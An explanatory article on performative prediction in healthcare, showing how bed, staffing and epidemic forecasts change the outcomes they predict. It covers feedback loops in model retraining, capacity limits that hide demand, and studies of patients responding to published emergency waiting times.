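# Forecasts that change what they forecast in hospitals and epidemics

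## How a forecast can change the outcome it describes

Hospitals forecast how many beds and nurses they will need, and public health agencies forecast how many people an epidemic will put in hospital. They make these forecasts to act on them, and their actions can change the outcome they forecast. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I promise", which carries out an act instead of describing one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces an older dispute, over whether anyone can forecast social events correctly, back to the 1950s.

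For example, a hospital with 100 staffed beds might receive a forecast that patients will need 120 beds next week. If its planners respond by postponing 25 planned admissions, patients will need only 95 beds, and nobody will have to wait in a corridor. A comparison of the forecast with the outcome would then show an error of 25 beds, even though the forecast prompted the postponements that caused the difference.

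The forecast of 120 beds was 25 too high as a prediction of what would happen, but it may have been exactly right as an estimate of what the hospital would need if it kept its surgical schedule. Adding the 25 postponed patients to the 95 occupied beds gives 120. This assumes that every postponed patient would have occupied a bed at the busiest point of the week, and that none of them was admitted anyway. If five of the 25 got worse at home and came in through the emergency department, they are already among the 95, so the original schedule would have filled 115 beds and the forecast was five too high. Nobody can tell from the 95 alone whether the forecast was right, because nobody observed the week with the original schedule.

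A model trained on the hospital's records has only the 95 to learn from. Training adjusts a model until its outputs are close to the recorded outcomes of past weeks, given what the planners knew beforehand (the season, the flu count and the surgical bookings). This week had all the signs of a crowded one, but the record pairs those signs with a demand of 95. After enough weeks like it, the model forecasts 95 when flu is heavy and the surgical list is full. The planners have 100 beds, so they postpone nothing, and patients need 120. If the model retrains on that week alone, it next forecasts 120, the planners postpone surgeries again, and the hospital needs 95. The forecast keeps alternating between 95 and 120, and it is wrong by 25 beds each time. A longer training history reduces the swing but doesn't fix the problem. A model that averages one week of 120 with one week of 95 forecasts 107.5,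 which neither course of action produces.

The 25 patients still need beds. If the hospital rebooks them all into a week that would otherwise have needed 85 beds, that week needs 110, and the original forecast has now affected the recorded bed count for a second week.

### The loop

People use data to make a forecast, then act on it, and their actions affect the outcome, which becomes new data. Geisinger Medical Center in Pennsylvania, which has about 350 adult beds and often fills more than 90% of them, is a real counterpart to the invented hospital. Tello, Reich and colleagues (2022) used five years of admissions there to build the model described in *Machine learning based forecast for the prediction of inpatient bed demand*.

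1. **Data.** The model takes in bed demand on the present day and on several earlier days, along with the previous day's counts of medical and surgical patients.
2. **Forecast.** It estimates demand one or two days ahead. In the better one-day version the error averaged about four beds a day over four test weeks. Those weeks came from past records, so the figure describes the model before anyone had acted on its output.
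3. **Action.** When a forecast is high, managers can send elective surgery to affiliated hospitals or reschedule it, speed up discharges and require nurses to work overtime.
4. **Outcome.** Surgery that moves elsewhere leaves beds free, and demand falls below what it would have been.
5. **New data.** The lower surgical count and the lower demand go into the next day's forecast. They also join the history on which a later version of the model will train.

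The lower count is a useful input to tomorrow's forecast because the hospital really is emptier. But it is a misleading training example, because it pairs a low outcome with conditions that would otherwise have produced a high one.

In Kehrenberg and colleagues' notation for the general case, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people are using the model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Performative prediction drops this assumption, so a model fitted to earlier data may be a poor fit for the data that its own use produces. Retraining gives a new θ, and the data can shift again.

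### Three routes from forecast to outcome

In the bed example, the forecast changes the outcome through staffing and capacity. Vural, Ozaydin and colleagues (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*, list further responses that a crowding forecast could prompt, such as calling in surge nurses and turning away non-essential transfers, but they had not yet tested whether their forecasts changed any decision. Jones, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, ran a live model at the Mayo Clinic from May to August 2025. It sent an e-mail alert when it put the probability of 31 or more people in the waiting room above 0.8. Staff used the alerts to shift resources, but the team did not measure whether waiting times changed. The model performed about as well in live use as it had in testing, perhaps because the responses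 barely changed crowding in the waiting room, or because other changes masked their effect. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Hospitals also postpone surgery without using a forecast. For six days in January 2026, a Des Moines hospital postponed elective operations that required an overnight stay, because it was already unusually full, according to KJAN's *UnityPoint Health-Des Moines postpones elective surgeries due to high number of patients*. A drop in recorded bed occupancy may therefore result from deliberate action that no model prompted.

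Forecasts can also act on a larger scale, through public policy. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) contrast epidemics with the weather, which people's responses to a forecast do not measurably change. In the United States and Britain, they write, significant national action on COVID-19 came only after Imperial College London had published projections of millions of deaths without social distancing. Once governments acted, the epidemic departed from those projections. Record and Pershing add that signs of the epidemic were widespread by then, so the projections cannot account for all of the response. Some philosophers count this kind of influence in a model's favour. *Performative paternalism* summarises an argument by van Basshuysen and colleagues that the COVID-19 models helped to reduce infections, as the public wanted, and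 that their poor predictive record need not be a fault.

Finally, a forecast can change the outcome by influencing patients' own choices. In an everyday example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation app identifies the fastest road out of a concert, the drivers all take it, and it is no longer the fastest. Similarly, a patient who sees a forecast of a long wait at an emergency department might go elsewhere or stay at home. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, raise the possibility that a triage model could alter when and how patients arrive. They add that a patient who knows that a "high-risk" label brings extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms to get it. These examples are illustrations rather than measured effects. Such effects would be hard to measure because, while a hospital can log the operations it postpones and a government publishes its orders,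 nobody records a patient's decision to treat a sprained wrist at home.

### The effect depends on the target

Whether a forecast changes the outcome it describes depends on the outcome. If a hospital adds nurses in response to a forecast, the extra nurses can change how long people wait, how long they stay and how many beds they occupy, but not how many people fall ill.

In a pilot at a large American emergency department, described in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025) forecast the next day's arrivals and recommended a number of nurses to match. Arrivals averaged 245 a day in the 57 days before the system came into use and 249 a day in the 69 days after, a difference well within chance. But patients waited about two minutes longer for each nurse short of the recommended number, after adjustment for how busy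 the department was. Managers could therefore act on the arrivals forecast with little effect on the number of arrivals, whereas a forecast of waiting times could have changed the waits it predicted by prompting changes in staffing. *Nurse Staffing and Emergency Department Crowding*, which compares hospitals in ten US states, also found that patients stayed longer and more of them left without being seen in hospitals where more emergency nurses reported inadequate staffing.

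Bed forecasts depend on length of stay because, when a hospital is in a steady state, beds in use equal admissions per day multiplied by the average stay in days. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) studied 77,289 admissions in Japan and matched patients whose wards had fewer nursing hours per patient than usual with similar patients on adequately staffed wards. Stays averaged 14.6 days for the patients on understaffed wards and 13.8 days for the others. With seven admissions a day, the longer stay fills about 102 beds and the shorter one about 97, so a 100-bed hospital would run out of beds only with the longer stay.

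However, the study is observational. Nursing hours per patient fall whenever a ward fills up, so crowding may cause understaffing as well as result from it. The analysis adjusts for the number of patients on the ward, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Whether acting on a forecast changes the outcome can also depend on how the outcome is defined. Tello and colleagues define bed demand as the number of patients in inpatient beds plus those who should be in one but are waiting elsewhere. Moving a patient from the emergency department to a newly opened bed leaves this number unchanged, while postponing an operation lowers it. Both actions would change the number of occupied beds.

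### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

The forecast of 120 beds was self-defeating because it led people to prevent the outcome it predicted. Fybish and Susnjak give the clinical example of a model that estimates each patient's risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge. A high estimate triggers follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient does not return. Record and Pershing observe that when a forecast is meant to change behaviour, everybody may want it to be self-defeating.

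A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts. Doctors who see a high predicted chance of death may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The rule withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which includes patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients die without the treatment, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out, because it no longer gives them ECMO.

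A self-fulfilling forecast can change how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome itself. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such prophecies "operative" and those that turn the outcome into the predicted one "transformative". If a patient dies because doctors stopped treatment, but would have died anyway, the prophecy was operative. Doctors at the bedside cannot tell the two kinds apart, and neither kind lets anyone learn whether the prediction was sound. Anyone who audits a model by its errors will find self-fulfilling forecasts harder to deal with than self-defeating ones, because a self-fulfilling forecast is recorded as a success and leaves no visible error to explain.

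### Forecasts and projections

Much of the argument over the 120 beds goes away if the planners say which kind of statement it was. A forecast says what will happen. A projection says what would happen under a stated scenario and makes no claim that the scenario will occur. "The hospital will need 120 beds" is a forecast. "The hospital would need 120 beds if all booked surgery went ahead" is a projection, and an outcome of 95 after 25 postponements does not refute it. (A conditional forecast gives a figure for each action the planners might take.)

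Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, add that a forecast should include the forecaster's uncertainty about behaviour and policy, while a projection treats some of these as assumed conditions. This standard is hard to meet when people will act on the forecast. A forecast that fully allowed for the postponements would have been 95, but planners who saw that figure would have postponed nothing.

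*Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the report of a workshop on epidemic modelling, records a speaker's complaint that people lump several kinds of statement together as "forecasts". The speaker used "projection" for an extrapolation that assumes present conditions stay constant, and "scenario" when the conditions change. Both depend on assumptions about conditions, and a reader who ignores those assumptions will misjudge the figures.

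### Drift from outside and change from the model

Models also lose accuracy for ordinary reasons, such as an ageing population, a new virus or the closure of a neighbouring hospital. Engineers call such change drift, and Fybish and Susnjak separate drift that comes from outside the model from drift that the model's own use causes. If demand in the example had fallen from 120 to 95 because a new clinic had opened across town, a model that learned from the new figure would forecast better. But if demand fell because planners acted on the forecast, a model that learned from the same figure would underestimate what demand would be without that action.

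The usual advice on maintaining models does not separate changes the model caused from changes with other causes. Vural and colleagues attribute drift to changes in workflow, policy and external conditions, and recommend monitoring that triggers retraining when accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues also advise retraining. This is sound when something other than the model caused the change. When the model caused it, retraining on the unadjusted record builds the model's own effect into the new version. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the shift would have happened with the model switched off, which no one can determine from the outcome figures alone.

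### Three ways to grade a prediction

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is AUROC. Among all pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, it is the share in which the model gives the higher risk to the person with the outcome. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might predict risks of 0.8 and 0.4 for two patients who return to hospital, and 0.5 and 0.1 for two who do not. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. The Mayo Clinic model scored 0.76 to 0.77 at identifying the most crowded hours.

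Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. If follow-up care prompted by the predictions prevents half of those cases, only about 10 patients have the outcome, and a model that was well calibrated before it was used now appears to overestimate risk.

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that an honest forecast scores best. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance that a hospital runs out of beds is 70%, a forecast of 70% averages 0.21, while a forecast of 50% or 90% averages 0.25. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes this conditional, stating that honesty is the only best response when the prediction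 does not affect the outcome. If any forecast above 50% prompts postponements that cut the chance of running out to 10%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.45, while one who withholds the warning by saying 50% gets a better average of 0.25.

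## Reading hospital demand records that earlier forecasts have shaped

A hospital's demand data records only the patients it could treat with the beds and staff it had, and earlier forecasts helped determine how many beds and staff there were. Anyone who trains or evaluates a model on this data therefore needs to know what the hospital forecast and how its managers responded.

### What hospitals forecast, and how far ahead

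Hospitals mostly forecast arrivals at the emergency department, admissions, beds in use, length of stay and the number of staff they will need. How managers can use a forecast depends largely on how much notice it gives them. Vural and colleagues suggest that with six hours' warning of a crowded evening, managers can call in backup doctors, open overflow treatment areas and clear inpatient beds faster. A whole-day forecast arrives in time for the morning planning meeting, where they can change staffing levels and reserve intensive care beds. *EmergInsight* (2026) describes a dashboard that forecasts emergency visits, including likely spikes in severe cases, for similar purposes.

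Admissions forecasts tend to look further ahead. England has a national tool that forecasts admissions through accident and emergency (A&E) departments one to three weeks in advance, with daily figures for each hospital trust and age group. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2024) lists bed managers, emergency consultants and senior planners among its expected users. By December 2025 about 170 people in 50 organisations were using it each month to plan shifts and bed space, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*. The government also credits the tool with faster treatment, but gives no waiting times from before and after its introduction. When the forecast is low, managers can move resources to planned care, according to NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting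 A&E admissions*.

*Forecasting hospital bed occupancy* (Fattouh, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple time-series model of beds in use at the University of Freiburg's medical centre, because more complex models cost more to maintain and are harder to interpret. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (2026) presents a model that predicts which surgical patients at a large English trust will need an intensive care bed, then combines these predictions into a total. In the three days before surgery, its totals were at least as accurate as those from the existing booking systems at two hospital sites.

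Length of stay matters to managers mainly because it determines the discharge date. A GE HealthCare product launched in September 2026 re-estimates each patient's discharge day every hour and forecasts capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead. In *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations*, Pennic (2026) names Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems as the first to implement it, so there are no results from its use yet.

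Hospitals often use their other forecasts to work out how many staff they need. *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals* (2025) calculates tomorrow's patients on a unit as today's patients plus admissions and transfers in, minus discharges and transfers out. A staffing ratio converts that total into the number of nurses needed, and a group of hospitals can then move nurses to wherever they expect a shortage. At one nurse for every four patients, a hospital that forecasts eight too few admissions will roster two too few nurses.

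### How capacity limits hide demand

A hospital with 100 staffed beds cannot record 101 in use. When more people need a bed, the extra demand is either missing from the bed count or recorded elsewhere. A diverted ambulance takes its patient to another hospital, which records the admission. A postponed operation appears in a later week's records. A patient who gives up and goes home counts as an arrival, but not as a treatment or an admission.

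These losses can be large. Sivey (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, examined emergency departments in the Australian state of Victoria, where nurses sort patients into five categories of urgency. About 9% of patients in the second-least urgent category and 12% in the least urgent left before a doctor saw them. City hospitals could also refuse ambulances when overcrowded, and did so 2% to 3% of the time.

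Bed counts omit some patients who are already in the hospital. *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (Church, 2026) quotes the president of Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, who said that more than 170,000 people had waited over 12 hours in English emergency departments in October 2026 for discharge, admission or transfer. Those who needed a bed were not counted as occupying one. Tello and colleagues' definition of demand at Geisinger includes patients waiting for a bed, but it leaves out anyone who went to another hospital.

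Counts for single wards can also mislead, because hospitals sometimes place patients on another specialty's ward when their own has no room. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* (2026) is about this practice. When medical patients fill a surgical ward, the ward's count looks like evidence of surgical demand.

The Erlang B formula, which engineers developed for telephone networks, gives an idea of how much demand a full hospital's occupancy records can miss. It uses the average demand and the number of beds to calculate the share of patients who will find every bed full, assuming that patients arrive at random and that anyone who finds no bed goes elsewhere. With 100 beds and enough demand to fill 100 on average, about 7.6% of patients find no bed, and occupancy averages 92 beds. If demand rises by 20%, to 120 beds, nearly 20% of patients find no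 bed, but average occupancy rises by only about 4%, to 96 beds.

*A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* (2024) applies the formula to hospitals and recommends an average occupancy of around 75% to 80% for a 1,000-bed hospital and less for smaller ones. A hospital that keeps to the recommended occupancy rarely fills up, so its count of occupied beds is close to true demand. But the paper finds that average occupancy in England is far too high, which makes English counts a poor guide to demand.

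One way round the limit is to calculate how many beds patients would fill if beds were unlimited. *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using $M_t/G_t/\infty$ Queueing Models* (2025) does this for neonatal intensive care, using arrivals and lengths of stay, and then works out how many beds would keep the risk of overflow acceptably low. The paper notes that the length-of-stay figures would need adjustment where crowding changes how long patients stay. Arrival figures need adjustment too, because they omit babies the unit sent elsewhere when it was full. Similarly, *Capacity Constraints and Inefficient Service Delivery*, on Japanese nursing facilities, cites evidence that such facilities become selective about admissions and discharges when beds are scarce.

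### A low forecast that lowers the next one

Suppose a hospital needs 90 beds on a third of days, 100 on another third and 110 on the rest, so demand averages 100. It has always staffed 110 beds, so every patient has had one. A new model then forecasts average demand of 99, just one bed too low, and managers cut staffing to 99 beds. Patients who find no bed go to another hospital. After each season, the model retrains on the average number of beds in use, and managers staff to the new forecast.

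| Season | Forecast and staffed beds | Beds in use on quiet, middling and busy days | Average in use | Average turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 90, 99, 99 | 96 | 4 |
| 2 | 96 | 90, 96, 96 | 94 | 6 |
| 3 | 94 | 90, 94, 94 | 92.7 | 7.3 |

The forecasts keep falling towards 90, the demand on the quietest days, even though as many people need a bed as before. The model also appears to improve, because its forecast is three beds above the recorded average in the first season, two in the second and 1.3 in the third. A manager looking at those errors would conclude that the model slightly overestimates demand and that the hospital can safely cut a little more.

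Most hospitals staff some beds beyond average demand, and this reserve can limit or reverse the decline. If managers always staff five beds more than the forecast, the decline stops at a forecast of 97.5. If they staff ten more, the forecast recovers from its initial error and returns to 100. The loop is most dangerous in hospitals short of money or nurses, because they keep the smallest reserves.

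The conditions for such a loop exist in England. The inputs that NHS England lists for its admissions tool include past admissions, weather, bank holidays and trust mergers, but not staffed beds, staffing levels or managers' actions. Managers can move resources away from emergency care when the forecast is low, and the UK government describes the tool as "constantly trained" on seasonal health data, so a reduced count could affect a later forecast. This doesn't show that a loop has occurred. Hospitals find it much harder to turn away emergency admissions than planned surgery, and a patient who waits 14 hours for a bed still eventually counts as an admission. But if a loop did occur, the tool's accuracy display, which overlays old forecasts on actual admissions, would not reveal it, because the forecasts and recorded admissions would fall together.

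### Whether a built bed is a filled bed

Extra capacity can also raise recorded demand. If a hospital opens more beds because of a high forecast, doctors may admit some patients they would otherwise have sent home, and the extra admissions lead to a higher forecast. Health researchers use the name Roemer's law for the general claim that new beds attract patients, popularly put as "a built bed is a filled bed". The law is named after Milton Roemer, who studied what happened in one region when a single hospital added many beds.

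Delamater, Messina and colleagues (2013), in *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?*, tested the claim on more than a million admissions in Michigan in 2010. For each postal area, they calculated the number of beds per person, giving less weight to beds that took longer to reach, and compared it with the days residents spent in hospital. They adjusted for age, income, education, ethnicity and insurance, and also for admissions for heart attacks, strokes and broken hips, which depend little on bed supply because doctors rarely doubt that these patients need a bed. Hospital use was about 0.2 standard deviations higher where bed availability was one standard deviation higher.

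The team repeated the analysis with the postal areas grouped in 268 different ways. More beds were associated with more hospital use in 254 of the groupings, and the other 14 showed no clear relationship. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on where the boundaries fall. But every grouping uses the same admissions, so the 254 results are not independent.

Delamater and colleagues accept that their study cannot establish that more beds cause more hospital use. Planners may have put hospitals where people were sicker, and the study's adjustments may not have fully accounted for this. Two earlier studies of Michigan, which compared larger regions, found no significant link between beds and use. The slogan isn't literally true, since residents' 5.3 million days in hospital would have filled only about 56% of the state's 26,180 licensed beds.

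The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Myth Busters #1* criticizes Roemer's law more harshly, arguing that it rests entirely on a single correlation from 1959. That ignores Roemer's later study of the hospital that expanded and the research since, only some of which supports the law. But the foundation has a point that a lot of policy rests on thin evidence. Many American states require a hospital to demonstrate unmet need before it adds beds, and they justify the requirement partly by Roemer's law. *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?*, a review of these rules, finds that they restrict expansion in at least some cases.

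Michigan applies its rule by forecasting demand for beds and comparing it with supply. If extra beds increase use, a forecast based on past use will overstate need in areas with plenty of beds. If a shortage has been hiding demand, the same forecast will understate need in areas with too few. In both cases, the forecast tends to preserve the existing distribution of beds.

When a hospital opens ten beds and they fill immediately, the new patients may be people whom the hospital used to turn away, or people whom its doctors would previously have treated at home. The bed count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of refusals would help. If refusals fall by about as much as admissions rise, the new beds are mostly meeting demand that already existed.

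### What shorter waits do to emergency demand

Sivey measured something similar in emergency departments, using 2.7 million visits to 38 hospitals in Victoria between mid-2008 and mid-2010. Simply comparing waiting times with patient numbers would be misleading, because a rush of patients lengthens the wait, so Sivey needed something that lengthened the wait for people with minor problems without affecting how many of them turned up.

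Sivey used the arrival of patients whose lives were in immediate danger to predict waiting times. Doctors and nurses leave other patients to treat these emergencies, so everyone else waits longer. Such patients arrived in about 7% of the three-hour periods in the data. Low-urgency patients waited 70 minutes on average in those periods and 54 minutes in the others. Sivey then estimated how the number of low-urgency patients treated varied with the predicted wait. The analysis compared each hospital with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all the hospitals at once, such as bad weather.

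For every 1% increase in the wait, the number of low-urgency patients who received treatment fell by about 0.25%, and the number in the least urgent category fell by 0.43%. Leaving the life-threatening cases out of the analysis gave a fall of only 0.02%, because busy periods hid the effect.

The method would fail if whatever brought in the critical patients also changed the number of minor cases. To check for this, Sivey compared waits before and after critical arrivals. A critical arrival was associated with longer waits in the three hours after it, but not in the three hours before, when it could not have caused them. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which drops to 0.16% when the analysis uses two-hour periods, perhaps because patients have less time to give up, and rises to 0.30% with four-hour periods.

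The hospitals treated about 55 low-urgency patients a day each, after an average wait of about 55 minutes. Cutting the wait by 20%, to 44 minutes, would increase the number treated by 20 × 0.25% = 5%, or about 2.7 patients a day. (Sivey's text gives 1.65, which doesn't fit the daily averages in the same paper.)

Most of these 2.7 patients would have come anyway but, without the cut in waits, left before seeing a doctor. Sivey also estimated how waiting times affect the number of people who walk out, and that effect accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25, or about 2.2 of the extra patients. The remaining half a patient a day would be a rise of roughly 1% in the 60 or so low-urgency patients who register. Even this small rise is uncertain, because the gap between the two estimates is well within their margins of error. After the cut in waits, a hospital that forecasts patients treated would therefore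 record 5% growth, while one that forecasts registrations would record 1% or none.

These figures describe a change that lasts a few hours and affects people already at the hospital. Victoria published no live waiting times in those years, so people at home had little way of knowing. If waits stayed short for months, people would find out and more of them would come. Sivey therefore treats 0.25% as a lower bound on the long-run response. For the same reason, a hospital that adds 10% more capacity should expect low-urgency waits to fall in the long run by at most the 36% that Sivey predicts.

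### What to record

To undo these effects later, an analyst needs information that the usual demand figures leave out.

- The forecast as issued, with its date, model version and range of uncertainty. Rerunning the model afterwards on corrected data may produce a figure that no manager ever saw.
- Who saw the forecast, and when. Login records help, but they miss some readers. Users of the English admissions tool have been able to download its figures since December 2024, and can pass the file to colleagues who never log in. Days when nobody looked at the forecast offer a rough comparison, although managers may be more likely to skip it when the hospital is quiet.
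- The action taken and the plan it replaced, along with the beds and nurses available on each shift. A decision to do nothing belongs here too, as does any action that managers would have taken without the forecast.
- Demand turned away, which includes diverted ambulances, refused transfers, postponed operations and patients who left unseen. The hospital should also count those still waiting for a bed. Each entry needs a patient identifier, or someone whose operation moves to the following week will count twice. No hospital can log the people who stayed at home because they expected a long wait.

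In the third season of the example above, the hospital had an average of 92.7 beds in use and turned away 7.3 patients a day, which add up to the true demand of 100. If the hospital had recorded its staffed beds but not its refusals, an analyst could still identify the days when it was full. If 94 beds were in use on a full day, demand was at least 94, and statistical methods for censored data can use that information, given an assumption about how far demand rises on busy days. Without the number of staffed beds, the analyst couldn't distinguish a full day at 94 from a day when only 94 people needed a bed.

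## Testing whether patients respond to published waiting times and forecasts

Hospitals can't count the people who stay at home because they expect a long wait. But many hospitals now publish their emergency waiting times, and researchers can check whether fewer patients arrive after the published figure rises. As in Sivey's study of actual waits, a simple comparison of waits and arrivals can mislead, because a rush of patients also lengthens the wait.

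### What the published figures measure

Most published figures describe recent waits and are not forecasts. Public hospitals in Hong Kong, for example, publish the 95th percentile of waits among patients who saw a doctor in the past three hours, meaning that only one in 20 of them waited longer. They update the figure every 15 minutes and tell the public that it is not an estimate of the current wait. Other hospitals usually publish the average wait over the past few hours.

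Patients may well treat a published figure for past waits as a forecast, so a study of its effects can show whether people respond to a published number. It can't show how far a forecast changes its own accuracy, because a report of past waits contains no prediction that the response could make wrong. People might also respond more strongly to a real forecast if they found it reliable. Evidence from Niagara Health, a hospital group in Ontario, is especially useful because it publishes a forecast.

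### How many patients respond

Park, Ouyang and colleagues analysed 1.3 million visits to 17 public emergency departments in Hong Kong for *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements* (2025). Using each patient's home district, they compared the department the patient chose with the alternatives, by distance and by the waits posted shortly before the patient arrived. Their statistical model divides patients into those who take posted waits into account and those who ignore them, and estimates the size of each group from patients' choices.

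In the model, 3.1% of patients were in the sensitive group, and they would travel an estimated 4.8 km further to save an hour of waiting. The second-nearest department was on average 5.1 km further away than the nearest, so a typical sensitive patient would go there if it saved a little over an hour of waiting. Urgent patients were less likely to be sensitive, but the sensitive ones disliked waiting more.

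Nobody asked the patients whether they had looked at the website, so the 3.1% is inferred from their behaviour. The model assumes that everyone who needs emergency care goes to one department or another, so it can't count people who saw a long wait and stayed at home.

The response looked larger in Hamilton, Ontario. *Do Patients Respond to Posted Emergency Department Wait Times* (2021) compared arrivals before and after the launch of a website showing estimated waits across the city. Linear models, which assume that every extra minute has the same effect, showed only modest changes. In non-linear models, which allow the effect to vary with the length of the wait, a 60-minute rise in a site's posted wait was followed by 10% fewer arrivals there over the next hour, while arrivals at the city's other sites increased. This is consistent with patients switching sites, but only when waits were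 very long.

The 10% figure is an association and may not be an effect of the website, because a long posted wait often follows a rush of patients, and a rush eventually ends even if nobody reads the website. Data from before the launch help separate the two explanations, though other things may have changed since then.

An earlier Canadian study is much weaker evidence. Two hospitals in London, Ontario, 8.5 km apart, began publishing their average waits in February 2009 and updated them once a day. Xie and Youash (2011), in *The effects of publishing emergency department wait time on patient utilization patterns*, report that patients then shifted towards the hospital with the shorter wait, but their regression results don't support this. The p-values for the shift are 0.14 when one hospital had the shorter wait and 0.84 when the other did, both well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The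 text also reports a fall in the 95th percentile of waits, while the paper's figures show a rise from 270 to 287 minutes at one hospital and from 260 to 266 at the other. The study leaves open whether patients responded. A daily average would also be a poor guide to which hospital is quicker at a given hour.

Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov (2019), in *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, studied hospital networks in the United States. If patients choose the hospital with the shorter posted wait, they reduce the load on the busier hospital and add to it at the quieter one, which should bring the two waits closer together. They found evidence that patients take posted waits into account and that this can improve coordination between hospitals. They also found signs of an unwelcome side effect, in which waits swing back and forth between hospitals.

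### A natural experiment with a published forecast

Every six minutes, a machine learning model predicts the wait at Niagara Health's three emergency departments and at its two urgent care centres, which have fewer resources and mostly see less serious cases. Patients see only a rounded version on the website, where a forecast of 56 minutes appears as 30 minutes and one of 57 minutes appears as 60.

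Strobel (2023), who also led the Hamilton study, used this rounding as a natural experiment in *Waiting for Dr. Godot*. A site with a forecast of 56 minutes should be about as busy as one with a forecast of 58, but its displayed wait is half an hour shorter. Strobel compared sites with forecasts up to three minutes below each rounding point with sites up to three minutes above it, and tracked how many patients were waiting over the next three hours.

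A 30-minute increase in the displayed wait reduced the number of people waiting by about 15% at urgent care centres and 2% at emergency departments. The journal version of the study, *Who responds to longer wait times?* (Strobel, 2024), reports the same percentages. The effects were small in absolute terms, at 0.4 of a patient in urgent care and 0.1 in an emergency department. For most waits, a 1% increase in the displayed wait cut the number waiting by 0.1% to 0.2%, somewhat less than the 0.25% that Sivey estimated for actual waits in Australia.

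Most of the missing patients were less urgent cases, but when the displayed wait was around four hours, the number of seriously ill patients fell too. That estimate is noisy, and Strobel had no data on what happened to these patients, some of whom may have gone to a family doctor or a hospital outside the group. Even so, the drop is a reason for caution about publishing forecasts of very long waits.

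These results also give a rough idea of how self-defeating the forecast is. If the wait shrinks in proportion to the number of people waiting, showing an extra 30 minutes would cut a one-hour wait at an urgent care centre by about nine minutes, and a two-hour wait at an emergency department by less than three minutes. Strobel did not measure the change in waits, so these figures depend on that assumption.

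The natural experiment has a flaw. The model produced far more forecasts just above some rounding points than just below them, and neither Strobel nor the company behind the model could explain why. At the lowest rounding point there were 5,089 observations above and 852 below. If the model is more likely to produce the higher figure in particular circumstances, the two groups may not be as alike as the method requires. The imbalance is much smaller for longer waits, with 1,418 observations above and 1,343 below at the point where the display changes from 180 to 210 minutes.

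### How out-of-date figures send patients to the wrong hospital

Suppose hospital A had a rush at lunchtime and has since cleared it. At 4 p.m. a new patient would wait 30 minutes, but the posted figure is still four hours because it includes people who arrived during the rush. Hospital B posts a wait of one hour. Patients who check the website go to B and wait longer than they would have at A. As B's queue grows, its posted figure stays at one hour for a while, because a wait is recorded only when it ends. By the evening B has a long posted wait and A a short one, so patients who check the website go to A, even if B has caught up.

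This is the same kind of alternation as in the bed forecast that swings between 95 and 120, but here a delay in the data causes it. Faster updates can't remove the delay completely because, as *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) points out, people look up a wait before they set off, so the figure is somewhat out of date when they arrive.

A few patients going to the wrong hospital do little harm, but the danger grows as more patients use the posted waits. *Impact of announced wait time information on emergency department overcrowding mitigation* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a simulation of the three public emergency departments on Hong Kong Island. The researchers based the simulation on 317,519 visits from 2019 and varied both how the posted wait was calculated and the share of walk-in patients who used it.

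When no one used the figures, patients waited 78 minutes on average. When everyone used a perfect, constantly updated prediction, the average fell to 56 minutes because patients spread themselves across the three departments. The method Hong Kong uses, the 95th percentile of recent waits, also cut the average wait by 9% when 10% of walk-in patients used it. Beyond about 20%, additional users made congestion worse. When everyone used it, the average wait was 96% longer than with no posted figure.

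Real forecasts did much better. Zou and colleagues tested a linear regression and a neural network that predict the wait from current conditions. Both kept the average wait within 4% of the result for perfect prediction. Five-minute updates were nearly as good as continuous ones, but with half-hourly updates even the neural network lost some of its benefit when most patients used it.

As more patients followed the figures, the errors of the simpler methods fell at first and then rose, while those of the regression and the neural network stayed fairly stable. A hospital therefore can't rely on an accuracy test from a period when hardly anyone looked at its website.

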